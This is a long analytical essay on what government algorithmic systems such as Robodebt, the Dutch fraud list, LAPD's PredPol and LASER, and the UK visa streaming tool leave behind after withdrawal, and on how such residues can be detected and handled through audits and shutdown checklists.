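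*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how workers and managers might not notice a loss of skill until the software is gone. It examines an accounting firm whose staff could no longer carry out one process without their software. Because the software was reliable, staff stopped following what it did, stopped practising the task and checked the results less carefully. As their understanding faded, they depended on the software more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

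The researchers' definition of skill erosion also includes skills that people never develop. After ten years of automation, an office may have both experienced staff who have forgotten a procedure and newer staff who never learned it. A refresher course might be enough for the experienced staff, but the newer staff would need to learn the procedure from the beginning.

The 2018 paper also cites two studies with less negative results. One found no deskilling among users of business-management software. In the other, staff lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. That exchange can work well while the system runs, but knowing how to operate the old software is of little use after it is withdrawn.

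### Do staff keep expecting the tool's output?

This is the least documented of the three effects. Investigators of Robodebt, the Dutch fraud list and LASER examined records, rules and decisions, but their main reports do not compare how the same caseworkers or officers judged cases before and after the tool was withdrawn. Such studies may exist for other agencies, but for these three tools, the idea that they continued to influence staff's judgment after withdrawal is mostly an inference.

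The clearest evidence comes from Services Australia, where specialists put disputed debts on hold once they could no longer use income averaging. But the specialists were following instructions, so the holds are evidence of the agency's procedure and only weak evidence of their own habits. Habits across whole agencies are even harder to trace, as the later Australian cases showed.

London's informal gang lists are closer to a habit, but officers kept them while the official list was still in use, so they had not yet had to work without it. The Los Angeles police chief may have been expressing this kind of expectation when he asked what would replace the department's tools, although the department was mapping crime long before it had PredPol.

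Expecting a tool's output can affect people's judgement. Some teachers in Bangladesh seem to have submitted harsh A-level grades because they thought the formula would raise them. But those teachers were expecting output from a system that had not yet run, whereas a caseworker whose tool has been withdrawn soon finds out that no score is coming.

Frimpong argues that staff can keep using a withdrawn tool's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices". This is plausible, but Frimpong supports it with general works on technology and organisations, not with observations of an office after a tool was withdrawn. Frimpong does cite a specific case for lost skill, that of the Finnish company.

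### Staff who ignored the tool

Staff can carry over little from a tool they never relied on. In Los Angeles, some police areas listed people without using LASER's points. Officers who spent less than a minute in a PredPol box had little reason to change how they thought about crime.

Some areas also listed people whom officers had informally suggested. If an officer kept watching one of those people after LASER ended, LASER may only have recorded a suspicion the officer already had.

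The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. If the doctors paid little attention to the AI, it would have had little effect on their skills, and their steady results after it was withdrawn may not be evidence about doctors who depend on such software.

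Participants in the experiments also resisted much of the bad advice. In the first 2023 experiment, those with the AI classified almost eight of the ten misleading images correctly. People who copied more of its errors tended to rate it as more helpful and accurate. An average effect can therefore come from a few staff who picked up a lot from a tool, while many picked up almost nothing.

In the 2023 experiment with 197 people, about 81 percent noticed errors in the AI's advice, but many of them still followed it. Bad information can also get into the files when staff are sceptical of it, as when Dutch tax officials recorded tips they did not believe.

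### From the laboratory to benefit offices and police forces

People can learn a tool's error only if they can see the pattern in it. The pattern was easy to see in the experiments because the AI always failed on one visible type of image. LASER's point system was nearly as simple, and an officer who knew it could keep treating gang membership and past street interviews as signs of danger. SyRI's risk model, however, was secret, so officials outside the project had very little to imitate.

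Caseworkers and police officers also differ from the participants in having training, supervisors and responsibility for real people, all of which could make them more careful. But they may use a tool for years, and they often don't find out whether a decision was right. Anyone can recheck the colour of a tissue sample, but an official who refuses someone a payment plan because they seem untrustworthy may never learn that the suspicion was unfounded. A false rule could therefore last much longer in an office than in a laboratory.

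The accounting case is a better guide than the colonoscopy studies to skill loss in benefit offices. Calculating a benefit, like accounting for fixed assets, requires knowledge of detailed rules and documents, and software can take over most of the work. Finding a polyp depends mainly on visual attention, and the doctors in the colonoscopy studies kept doing examinations throughout.

Robodebt had those conditions. Staff mostly stopped demanding records from employers, and some may have lost the skill of building a case from them. The trouble with the disputed debts does not prove that they lost this skill, because the specialists lacked evidence that a competent investigator would have lacked too.

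Patrol officers are less likely to lose skills, because PredPol advised them where to go but they still had to patrol, question people and make arrests. Analysts would be more at risk if software chose every patrol area for them. In Los Angeles, however, analysts mapped crime and drew LASER's zones themselves, so they were still practising these skills when the department withdrew PredPol and LASER.

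## Why do residues persist?

Loss of skill among staff can explain why an office struggles without a tool, but not why a label stays in a file or why agencies keep exchanging data. Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied why institutions keep rules and practices after their original use has ended. Little of their work concerns algorithms, so applying it to Robodebt or to FSV, the Dutch tax fraud list, is mostly inference. But their explanations lead to different predictions, and the known cases fit some better than others.

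### Laws and records that stay by default

A law normally stays in force until someone repeals it, and a record stays in a database until someone deletes it, even if nobody wants them to. *Regulatory Exit* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2015) describes Thomas Jefferson's objection to laws continuing by default. In 1789, he wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He thought the power of repeal was an inadequate substitute because factions and private interests could obstruct it.

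Ruhl and Salzman argue that governments plan carefully how to start a programme but rarely ask how they will end it. Meanwhile, the agency in charge and others come to benefit from the programme. Permits to graze livestock on US federal land, for example, are supposed to run for fixed terms but have become almost permanent.

If defaults are the main cause, what remains should depend more on expiry rules than on anyone's motives. The Dutch cases roughly fit. SyRI's project data had deletion deadlines, whereas FSV's software could not permanently delete a recorded suspicion. Section 64, the duty to exchange data in anti-fraud partnerships, survived the SyRI ruling. But FSV also had a retention limit, which the tax administration did not enforce while the list was in use, so expiry rules work only if software or a responsible person applies them.

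People sometimes also have a claim to what a programme has given them. Carhart (1975), in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law*, points to promissory estoppel, an American legal doctrine under which a promise can bind the government if someone has acted on it, for instance by starting job training. The revised A-level grades raise a similar concern, because lowering a generous grade later would have hurt a pupil who had reasonably relied on it to take up a university place.

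Although defaults explain well why residues persist when nobody has noticed them, they don't adequately explain why Services Australia knowingly went on collecting averaged debts for months.

### When changing course becomes more expensive

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrow meaning of path dependence, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder. The term is often used more broadly to mean only that earlier events affect later ones.

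He illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from a half to two thirds, and a second red ball raises it to three quarters. Later draws matter much less. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the chance only from 50 to about 50.5 percent. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where. A technology or policy that becomes entrenched in this way may be worse than one that people passed over early on.

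Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence, partly because formal institutions resist change and partly because it is often unclear whether a policy works. In predictive policing, for example, the Los Angeles inspector general could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime, so the police had little evidence for changing how they chose places to patrol.

The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* lists the economist Paul David's three conditions for path dependence: the parts of a system have to fit together, a common technique becomes more valuable as more people use it, and investments are hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three. New lines nearly always copy the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when engineers would prefer another.

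By this standard, long use does not in itself create path dependence. The Los Angeles police used PredPol for about nine years and then ended it immediately with one memo, because officers could patrol without it and analysts already had other ways to map crime. The exam boards used the A-level formula only once, yet the grades that schools had submitted with it in mind still stood after its withdrawal, which rising costs cannot explain.

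A simpler explanation is that changing a routine takes more effort than keeping it, even if that effort never increases. Someone has to rewrite the guidance, alter the forms and train the staff now, while the benefit comes later and often goes to other people. FSV's managers planned to withdraw unnecessary access permissions, but nobody got round to it. If the effort stays constant, a late clean-up should be about as difficult as an early one, and the next redesign of the office's software may be an easy time to do it. Comparing early and late clean-ups of similar systems would help to show whether delay makes the work harder.

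### Systems that other processes depend on

Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could abandon stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms embedded in larger systems. Removing an embedded algorithm forces changes in the parts that rely on it, which they call a domino effect. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of those affected asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court ruled against it. Officials then had to rush to develop a new way of allocating care, which included training human assessors.

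The finding is plausible, but Johnson and colleagues reached it by comparing the histories of 40 publicised cases, without measuring how embedded each system was. Chatbot users can also see what the system does and complain publicly, whereas people assessed by a government algorithm may not know it exists. Johnson and colleagues identify this as a separate reason why some systems ended sooner. They also found that ending a system through the courts took years. The slow end of the Arkansas algorithm could therefore have had several causes, and the study cannot show how much each contributed.

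The finding also concerns how hard a system is to stop using, which differs from how much it leaves behind. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists publicised harmful advice from its chatbot, Tessa. The association then abandoned Tessa. A chatbot is easy to switch off, but doing so could not by itself restore the helpline.

Dependence explains persistence better when one process automatically restarts another. Services Australia froze some Robodebts, but its repayment software could put money towards a frozen debt after a person had paid off an unrelated one. No official had to support income averaging for this to happen. If dependence was the cause, separating the debts in the software should have stopped these payments, whatever staff believed about the scheme.

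### What an organisation keeps from its founding

In the 1960s the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations take on features of the period in which they are founded and often keep them long afterwards. His example was the building industry, which still organised work by craft, partly because this suited construction and partly because of tradition and vested interests. Later researchers called this process organisational imprinting, which is a narrower idea than Ehsan and colleagues' algorithmic imprint.

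Imprinting predicts that a unit set up to run an algorithm will keep its methods longer than an older unit that adopted the algorithm. The small intelligence units that ran LASER in Los Angeles are the most likely example, since the department kept them and gave them more work. A researcher could test this by comparing their methods with those of police teams that existed before LASER and used its bulletins.

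The Dutch intervention teams show the risk of applying the idea too freely. They are older than SyRI, so if their founding still shapes how they work, the influence comes from an earlier anti-fraud policy.

### Practices that people take for granted

Organisations do give up established practices, a process the management scholar Christine Oliver called deinstitutionalisation in 1992. Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, quotes her definition, in which the legitimacy of an established practice "erodes or discontinues". Oliver thought political, functional and social pressures could cause this if they were strong enough to overcome inertia. Powerful people may turn against a practice, it may stop being useful, or the surrounding society may stop accepting it.

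Court rulings, failed audits and protests are pressures of this kind, but they were often directed at a particular tool. Opponents of Robodebt attacked averaging and the burden it put on recipients, but did not generally demand that the government stop recovering valid overpayments. On Oliver's theory, practices that nobody attacked should have survived, and the agency did keep collecting debts.

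Aksom thinks Oliver was too optimistic. In his view, people cannot reconsider a practice they regard as the only natural way to do something, even if it no longer works. Organisations abandon only practices that are merely popular, and replacing these can make an organisation look modern. An algorithm would be one of these popular techniques, while comparing records to find fraud might be so familiar to officials that they never question it.

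Aksom's theory fits the Dutch events well, but it is difficult to disprove. If an organisation abandons a practice, Aksom can reply that the practice was never fully taken for granted. Services Australia had used income averaging since the early 1980s and gave it up in 2019. Oliver's theory would explain this as legal pressure ending an established practice, whereas Aksom's would require that officials had found averaging useful for almost four decades without taking it for granted. To test Aksom's theory fairly, researchers would have to identify the taken-for-granted practices before the pressure began.

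### Reluctance to admit fault

*A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977), an essay for the research organisation RAND, describes ending a public programme as "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult" that few people had studied it. DeLeon recommended giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones.

Frimpong applies a similar idea to withdrawn AI systems. An organisation may avoid naming a responsible person because doing so can create legal risks and damage its reputation. It then has trouble learning from the failure or making repairs. Staff may also keep using the system's reasoning to justify their earlier decisions.

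Johnson and colleagues give examples of both denial and openness. When an Instagram user described a harmful exchange with Tessa, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. Twitter, by contrast, immediately acknowledged concerns about racial bias in its photo cropping. Organisations that accepted criticism at once could act more quickly. But admitting to badly cropped photographs is much easier than admitting to hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, so the seriousness of the fault may explain both the denial and the delay.

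Services Australia cited the class action as a reason to be cautious about contacting people with averaged debts. This more direct evidence suggests that legal risk delayed at least part of the repair.

But admitting fault does not remove the other obstacles. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, yet Frimpong reports that, according to government figures from that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. If reluctance to admit fault is the main problem, repairs should speed up noticeably when leaders who had no part in the original decision take over. If repairs do not speed up, the remaining obstacles are probably in the law, the records or the staff's workload.

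### Did the policy come before the algorithm?

All of these explanations depend on the system having left something behind. A rival explanation is that the algorithm was only one way of carrying out an existing policy, so a government that withdraws the algorithm still has the policy and will find another way to pursue it. On this view, the result comes from a political choice and not from the software, so it should not be called a residue.

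Research on how policies end supports this account. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article in *Policy Sciences*, most policy terminations lead to a successor policy. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, identifies cost, inefficiency and political ideology as three reasons for ending programmes and considers ideology the most important. Many algorithmic systems ended for reasons other than ideology, such as a court ruling or a budget crisis. If the government's political aims had not changed, it would probably look for a replacement.

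The stated purposes of some systems also support this explanation. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners had openly wanted to reduce Medicaid spending by cutting care. Some also valued automation because they thought the nurses who assessed patients had "too much empathy" to cut hours. A state with that aim could withdraw its algorithm and still pursue it by giving the nurses a stricter form.

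The rival account is convincing for several of the larger things that continued, because their purpose existed before the tool and outlived it. Australian officials averaged income long before 2015, Los Angeles police were already sending patrols to hotspots, and the Dutch parliament passed the WGS for partnerships that had never depended on SyRI.

Earlier policy is a much weaker explanation for residues that it did not require, such as the forced ranking of A-level pupils and the grades that some English schools lowered in anticipation of the formula. Software can also change how widely a policy is applied without changing the policy itself. Income averaging existed before Robodebt, but the old policy cannot explain the number of false debts.

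Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews 12 articles on why public organisations survive or disappear. The researchers agreed that these organisations are "far from immortal", which counts against any general claim that institutions keep everything. But they defined termination very differently. In one study, where even a change of name counted, 58 percent of the organisations sampled had ended within 23 years. In another, which used a different definition, 109 of 153 (71 percent) had ended over the same length of time. Researchers who study an organisation's legacy are more likely to say that it has adapted and survived.

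The Los Angeles police and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition disagree in much the same way about whether LASER ended. Kuipers and colleagues suggest studying transitions instead of using the language of life and death. For LASER, this would mean recording separately what happened to its aims, legal powers, staff, data and methods. Both sides could accept such a record without agreeing on whether the programme had ended.

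A comparison with places that had the same policy but no algorithm would be more informative. Suppose two states both want to reduce home care, and each cuts the hours of 5 percent of patients a year. One state then introduces an algorithm and later withdraws it. After the withdrawal, that state cuts the hours of 12 percent of patients a year, and the other cuts the hours of 6 percent. The rate has risen by 7 percentage points in the first state and 1 point in the second. The shared policy could explain a rise of 1 point in each state. The other 6 points in the first state could be a residue of the algorithm, if nothing else changed differently in the two states.

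Los Angeles allows a rough comparison, because LASER had reached only 16 of the police department's 21 areas by 2018. If the other five later adopted the same patrol methods to the same extent, a citywide policy would be a better explanation than LASER. The comparison would have to account for differences in violent crime, because the department probably did not choose the 16 areas at random.

### Matching the explanations to the cases

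More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For each case, the table gives the explanation that seems to fit best and the evidence that would strengthen it.

| What continued | Likeliest explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange after SyRI | The law stayed in force | Agencies exchange much less once the duty ends |
| Unproven suspicions in FSV | The software kept records by default | Similar lists with automatic deletion hold few old suspicions |
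| Payments towards frozen Robodebts | Debts shared one repayment system | The payments stop once engineers separate the debts |
| Little direct contact about averaged debts | Officials feared legal consequences | Contact increases soon after a settlement |
| Unneeded access to FSV | Changing the routine took more effort than keeping it | Access falls when permissions expire automatically |
| LASER's intelligence units | The units kept methods from their early work | Older units drop the same methods sooner |
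| Hotspot patrols after PredPol | The purpose outlived the tool | Police forces that never used PredPol patrol in the same way |

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A police analyst might keep sending patrols to a former LASER zone for several reasons. The old patrols may have led police to record more crime there, in which case the analyst needs better records or a way to correct for the bias. The analyst may have learned to think of the area as dangerous, which calls for retraining. Or a commander may have decided to concentrate patrols there, in which case better data or training would make little difference without a change of policy.

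An experiment could separate these possibilities. The department could give the analyst a map based only on crimes that victims reported, with the street names removed. If the analyst no longer chose the old zone, the department could put the names back. If the analyst then chose the zone again, that would suggest that the analyst's beliefs mattered, while a different choice would suggest that the records did. If the analyst chose other places both times but the commander still sent patrols to the zone, the cause would be the commander's decision.

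The same problem arises with laws. Repealing Section 64 would help if Dutch agencies exchange data mainly because the section obliges them to. If they exchange data because they want to find fraud, they would probably ask parliament for another legal basis. In that case, only changing that aim, or strictly limiting how they pursue it, would have much effect.

Deleting a label like those in FSV stops later officials from finding the suspicion in the file. It does not reopen a refused request for a payment plan, and it may not change the mind of an official who remembers the label.

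## How are residues found, and would a formal shutdown procedure help?

Johnson and colleagues divide the abandonment of an algorithm into six phases, from the discovery of a harm to the system's "death". The search for residues after that has fallen to ombudsmen, courts, regulators, journalists and researchers, and sometimes to the agency itself.

### Who found what, and how long it took

The table shows the time from the end of a system's official use to the first dated evidence that someone had found a residue or possible residue.

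| What came to light | Route | Withdrawn | Found | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI: duty to exchange data still in force | Court | February 2020 | Same day | 0 |
| Income apportionment: old debts wrongly calculated | Tribunal | December 2020 | February 2021 | 0.2 |
| Robodebt: 97,000 more debts to check for averaging | Agency's own search | November 2019 | February 2020 | 0.2 |
| PredPol: old forecasts still online | Journalists | April 2020 | January 2021 | 0.8 |
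| A-levels: grades influenced by the ranking | Researchers' interviews | August 2020 | From July 2021 | 0.9 |
| Amazon: reduced version of the hiring tool | Staff talking to a journalist | Early 2017 | October 2018 | About 1.7 |
| Robodebt: repayments going towards frozen debts | Ombudsman | November 2019 | 2021 | 1 to 2 |
| Dutch tax fraud list: exported copies | Regulator | February 2020 | 2021 | 1 to 2 |
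| LASER: plans for similar patrol areas | Information requests | April 2019 | 2021 or later | About 2 or more |
| Visa streaming tool: unofficial risk notes, origin unknown | Inspectors | August 2020 | January 2023 | 2.4 |
| London gangs matrix: informal lists | Regulator | 2024 | November 2018 | Over 5 years before |

These delays do not show which route is fastest, because each depends on when someone started looking and most routes appear only once. They probably also understate the usual delay, since the table leaves out residues that nobody has found yet. The London lists came to light early because a regulator was already checking the matrix while police were using it, so an agency can start looking before a shutdown.

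### What each route tends to miss

An ombudsman can demand documents and examine a whole programme. But ombudsmen hear mainly from people who know something has gone wrong, and they depend on honest answers, which Australia's ombudsman did not get in 2017. A tribunal hears one person's case at a time, so it can correct one debt while thousands of others with the same fault stay in force, as happened in Australia with debts calculated by averaging income.

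Courts answer the questions that the parties bring. If a government gives up a system before the hearing, no judge examines it at all.

Information requests produce only what someone wrote down, and the person asking has to guess that it exists. They are good for finding maps, guides and emails but don't reveal lost skills or unwritten habits. Journalists can find leaked files and people willing to talk, but a dull leftover such as an unneeded access permission seldom makes a story.

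Staff usually know about unofficial shortcuts. They are less able to notice that they have lost a skill, as the Finnish accountants discovered, or that they learned a false rule from the software. Researchers can uncover beliefs and expectations through interviews, but they can't tell how common these are if only a few people take part. Inspectors can watch people at work and compare what they do with the official rules, but only at the offices they visit and only for a few days.

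### How the visa streaming tool sorted applications

Independent inspectors examined UK visa decisions while officials were using the streaming tool and after they had stopped. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced the tool in 2015. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), describes it as a decision tree. The tool used a series of yes/no questions about an applicant to reach a rating of green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk).

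The system relied on data about known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and took nationality into account. Staff in Croydon, south London, recalled that temporarily deleting one question had changed some cases from green to amber. The table shows Croydon's visit visa applications in January and February 2017 and the number of decisions managers expected an official to make in a day.

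| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Officials granted almost half of the red applications, so the rating did not determine the decision. The high refusal rate does not prove bias either, since an accurate tool would also produce one. But the inspectors saw a risk of confirmation bias, in which officials look for evidence that supports the rating and neglect evidence against it. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, the targets allowed six minutes per green application and 18 per red one. Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, except in general quality checks. When the inspectors disputed some decisions, managers seemed to use the rating to justify them.

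### The legal challenge and the replacement

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. JCWI argued that the tool was racially discriminatory and irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). It also objected to feedback loops, in which a nationality with many recorded problems gets more red ratings and closer scrutiny, leading to more refusals that make the nationality look even riskier.

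The Home Office rejected the claim of discrimination, HuffPost reports, but stopped using the tool from 7 August 2020, before a court could rule on it. In a letter quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, the department promised a redesign by 30 October.

The next inspection of visit visas took place from December 2022 to January 2023. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes an interim system that began as a manual check of four things:

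- The applicant had visited the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost the applicant no more than a tenth of their annual income.
- The applicant or their financial sponsor had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application that met at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to a junior official. The rest were "complex" and went to someone more senior.

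The interim system initially left out nationality, but the Home Office brought it back in 2021. Equality law lets a minister authorise closer examination of certain nationalities, and the streaming tool had relied on such an authorisation too. In November 2021 the department introduced a partly automated tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which also compares applications with risk profiles. Most profiles combine nationality with other details. One profile covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a certain centre. About 6 percent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

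### What inspectors found after the change

Neal, then the chief inspector, concluded that the Home Office had "designed out" the streaming tool's ethical problems and that the new system appeared to comply with equality law. His inspectors checked 100 applications chosen at random from one day. CARS had sent 96 to the right level of official and one clearly to the wrong level. In 81 cases the inspectors were completely satisfied that the routing had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, officials had written that they took the routing into account, but staff explained that this was standard wording.

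The inspectors also found practices that bypassed CARS. One office kept a digital notebook that the inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles. Some entries concerned characteristics protected by equality law, but nobody had assessed their effect on equality. In one office, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors were not satisfied that this had a legal basis. Staff allocating work in one office ignored non-complex results for applications from certain centres. The Home Office replied that it had implemented four of Neal's five recommendations, including one to stop using such unofficial sources.

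The inspection found no evidence that the notebook dates from the streaming tool, so it may not be the old red ratings in another form. Staff could have started it later because CARS left out risks they had noticed. One manager recalled that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", and thought that routing now influenced decisions less. This suggests that some of the old influence had gone, though it is only one manager's opinion.

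The Home Office still aimed to sort applicants by risk. In *An inspection of overstayers*, Tuckett (2026) reports over 200 risk profiles for visitors, compared with the 42 that Neal's inspectors had received. CARS classed 21.2 percent of visit visa applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. The Home Office maintains that CARS does not make decisions, but Tuckett's predecessor David Bolt, who led the inspection, notes in the foreword that routing affects how closely officials examine an application, and that the profiles remain secret.

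Those profiles rely partly on past refusals for deception, such as forged documents. If officials check one nationality more closely, they will probably find more forgeries among its applicants, which would then justify further checks. The new system could therefore have a feedback loop like the one JCWI objected to. The profiles also use asylum claims, which are less vulnerable to this because people make them after getting a visa. Neither inspection measured the effect.

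### Tracing copies of a score

To trace a score, an investigator starts with a copy of everything the system produced and lists the ways the information could have left the system, such as an export button, a nightly transfer or a circulated spreadsheet. The investigator then searches each destination for records of the same people with the same values.

Suppose a fraud system gave whole-number scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, and another department's database also has a score from 1 to 100 for the same people. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, they should match for about 1 percent of people by chance. If they matched for 90 percent, that would be strong evidence of copying.

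An unlabelled output can still be recognisable by its pattern. Averaged debts, for example, showed identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. But tracing depends on good logs, which the Dutch fraud list did not have, and searching files cannot recover what was said by telephone.

### Sampling past decisions

If a fault affects a share p of decisions, a random sample of n decisions will contain at least one faulty decision with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault affects 1 percent of decisions, a sample of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of including a faulty one. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes a sample of about 300.

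Neal's inspectors found one clearly misrouted application among 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from almost zero to about 5.4 percent, or up to about 340 of the 6,301 applications received that day. The sample is good evidence that CARS usually routed applications correctly, but it could easily have missed a problem that affected a small group.

Reading a file may not reveal why an official made a decision, as the 19 cases with standard wording show. A better test would be to give other officials the same files with the rating hidden and ask them to decide. If they granted many of the applications the first officials had refused, and these reversals were concentrated among red cases, the rating had probably influenced the refusals.

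### Comparing procedures

An investigator needs versions of the written procedure from before the system, from when it was running and from after its withdrawal. A step in all three is older than the system. A step in only the last two is a likely residue, although a new law or manager could have introduced it at the same time.

Written procedures can also differ from what staff and software do. The published rules for CARS counted travel in the past five years, but Neal's inspectors found that the tool was counting seven, a change that comparing documents alone would have missed. The Home Office said the longer period made up for the pandemic, when few people could travel.

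### Testing whether outcomes changed at withdrawal

If refusals fall when an agency withdraws a tool, the tool was probably causing some of them. If they stay the same, either the tool never affected them or its influence has persisted. Refusal figures from before the tool was introduced help to distinguish these possibilities.

Suppose officials refused 10 percent of a group's applications before the tool was introduced, 25 percent while using it and 20 percent after it was withdrawn. Refusals rose by 15 percentage points with the tool and fell by only 5 afterwards, so two thirds of the increase remained, or (20 − 10) ÷ (25 − 10). That remainder could be residue if nothing else had changed.

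Much else had changed by the time the Home Office withdrew the visa tool. It was the middle of the pandemic, and travel restrictions had sharply reduced applications. The department also had a poor record of measuring decision quality. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, it did not systematically compare decisions before and after it merged visa offices.

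A system with a cut-off allows a more precise test. Suppose a fraud system flagged everyone with at least 50 points. People with 49 and 51 points are nearly alike, except that only those with 51 have a flag on their file. If officials still investigate those with 51 much more often a year after the system is withdrawn, the flag is probably still having an effect. The test is possible only if someone has kept the old scores.

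### Frimpong's shutdown checklist

Frimpong proposes a checklist that would make searching for residue a routine part of withdrawal. It has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12, and each requires a minimum set of evidence, which an auditor could ask to see.

| Step | What the organisation does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers withdrawal | Criteria, risk threshold, signed authorisation |
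| 1 | Preserves the system's outputs and their effects | Archived outputs, decision logs, data snapshots |
| 2 | Records what the system was for and how people used it | Statement of intended use, map of where it ran, list of user roles |
| 3 | Reviews failures and near misses | Incident register, error figures, summary of causes |
| 4 | Checks whether the system contaminated other data | Record of where data went, dataset versions, retention plan |
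| 5 | Looks for surviving routines | Procedures before and after, maps of the workflow |
| 6 | Assesses lost skills | Staff interviews, training gaps, review of decision quality |
| 7 | Assesses lost trust and unequal harm | Complaints, feedback, figures on who was affected |
| 8 | Lets people challenge past decisions | Appeals channel, redress process, timetable |
| 9 | Makes someone responsible for the remaining risks | Named officer, map of responsibilities |
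| 10 | Makes repairs | Register of corrections, revised procedures, proof of retraining |
| 11 | Informs the public | Public notice, briefings |
| 12 | Records the lessons | Final review, revised purchasing terms |

Several of these steps would have helped in known cases. Step 1 would have stopped Dutch tax officials from erasing more than half of the fraud list on the day they switched it off. An auditor following step 5 might have found London's informal gang lists if they had visited the boroughs instead of reading headquarters' procedures.

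But the checklist cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Services Australia had never marked which debts came from averaging, so an archive of its records would not have identified them either. Step 6 has a similar weakness, because an auditor can't tell how much skill staff have lost without knowing how good they were before the system arrived.

A more serious omission is that no step requires an organisation to stop enforcing doubtful decisions while it checks them. Step 1, which Frimpong calls freezing the "decision footprint", preserves records but does not suspend decisions. An agency could therefore complete the early steps while still collecting debts, as Services Australia did for months. Requiring a pause in enforcement at the start would be a simple improvement.

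### Would an organisation document its own faults?

Frimpong objects that organisations tend to avoid assigning blame, yet step 9 of the checklist is to name someone responsible. In doing so, they would produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. An organisation that did this voluntarily would also take on burdens that its less candid competitors avoided.

Frimpong wants regulators to enforce the checklist, or large buyers to make it a condition of their contracts. Frimpong also wants the law to protect honest disclosure, as it does in aviation, where people can report mistakes without facing certain penalties. The protection would cover preserving outputs, reviewing incidents and naming who is responsible. Otherwise, mainly the organisations with the least to hide would adopt the checklist.

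Enforcing the checklist through contracts would suit a city that buys software from a vendor. It would work less well for Robodebt, where the agency ran the scheme itself and the damaging records were its own. In that case, a parliament, court or independent regulator would have to impose the checklist.

Protected disclosure could also conflict with compensation. Documents that the Robodebt royal commission made public helped claimants obtain a second, much larger settlement. If disclosure protections had kept such documents out of court, the people harmed might have received much less. Protecting individual staff who report mistakes, while leaving the agency liable, would avoid this conflict. But the agency would still have a motive to hide its faults, so outside enforcement would matter even more.

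### Official rules on retiring systems

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, which is revising it. The framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. This provision leaves each organisation to decide what evidence would show that it had succeeded. Another provision calls for an inventory of AI systems, which should at least make it harder to abandon one unnoticed.

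Australia's technical standard for government AI has 42 statements of what agencies should do across three phases, discover, operate and retire, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*. In the retire phase, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which wrote the standard, says agencies should phase out a system in a controlled way, follow data retention policies, assess the risks and provide a transition plan if necessary. Its summary of this phase does not mention reopening past decisions. The agency encouraged others to start applying the standard.

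Frimpong's checklist is much more specific than NIST's or the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance about what to look for and whom to compensate, but it lacks their authority because no government has endorsed it.

The definition of AI may leave a bigger gap. Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic. In *Visas*, Home Office minister Malhotra (2024) told Parliament that neither the visa streaming tool nor its successor used AI. The Australian standard gives guidance on machine learning, deep learning and generative AI, so an agency could argue that it did not apply to systems like these. A retirement rule would cover more of the known harm if it applied to any software or formula that strongly shapes decisions about people.

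### Deleting harmful data or keeping evidence

A false label can keep harming someone as long as officials can see it, but it may also be that person's only proof of why an agency refused them. The claimants in the SyRI case wanted all the data destroyed. But for people on the Dutch fraud list, early deletion could have made it impossible to show that they were refused a payment plan because they were under suspicion.

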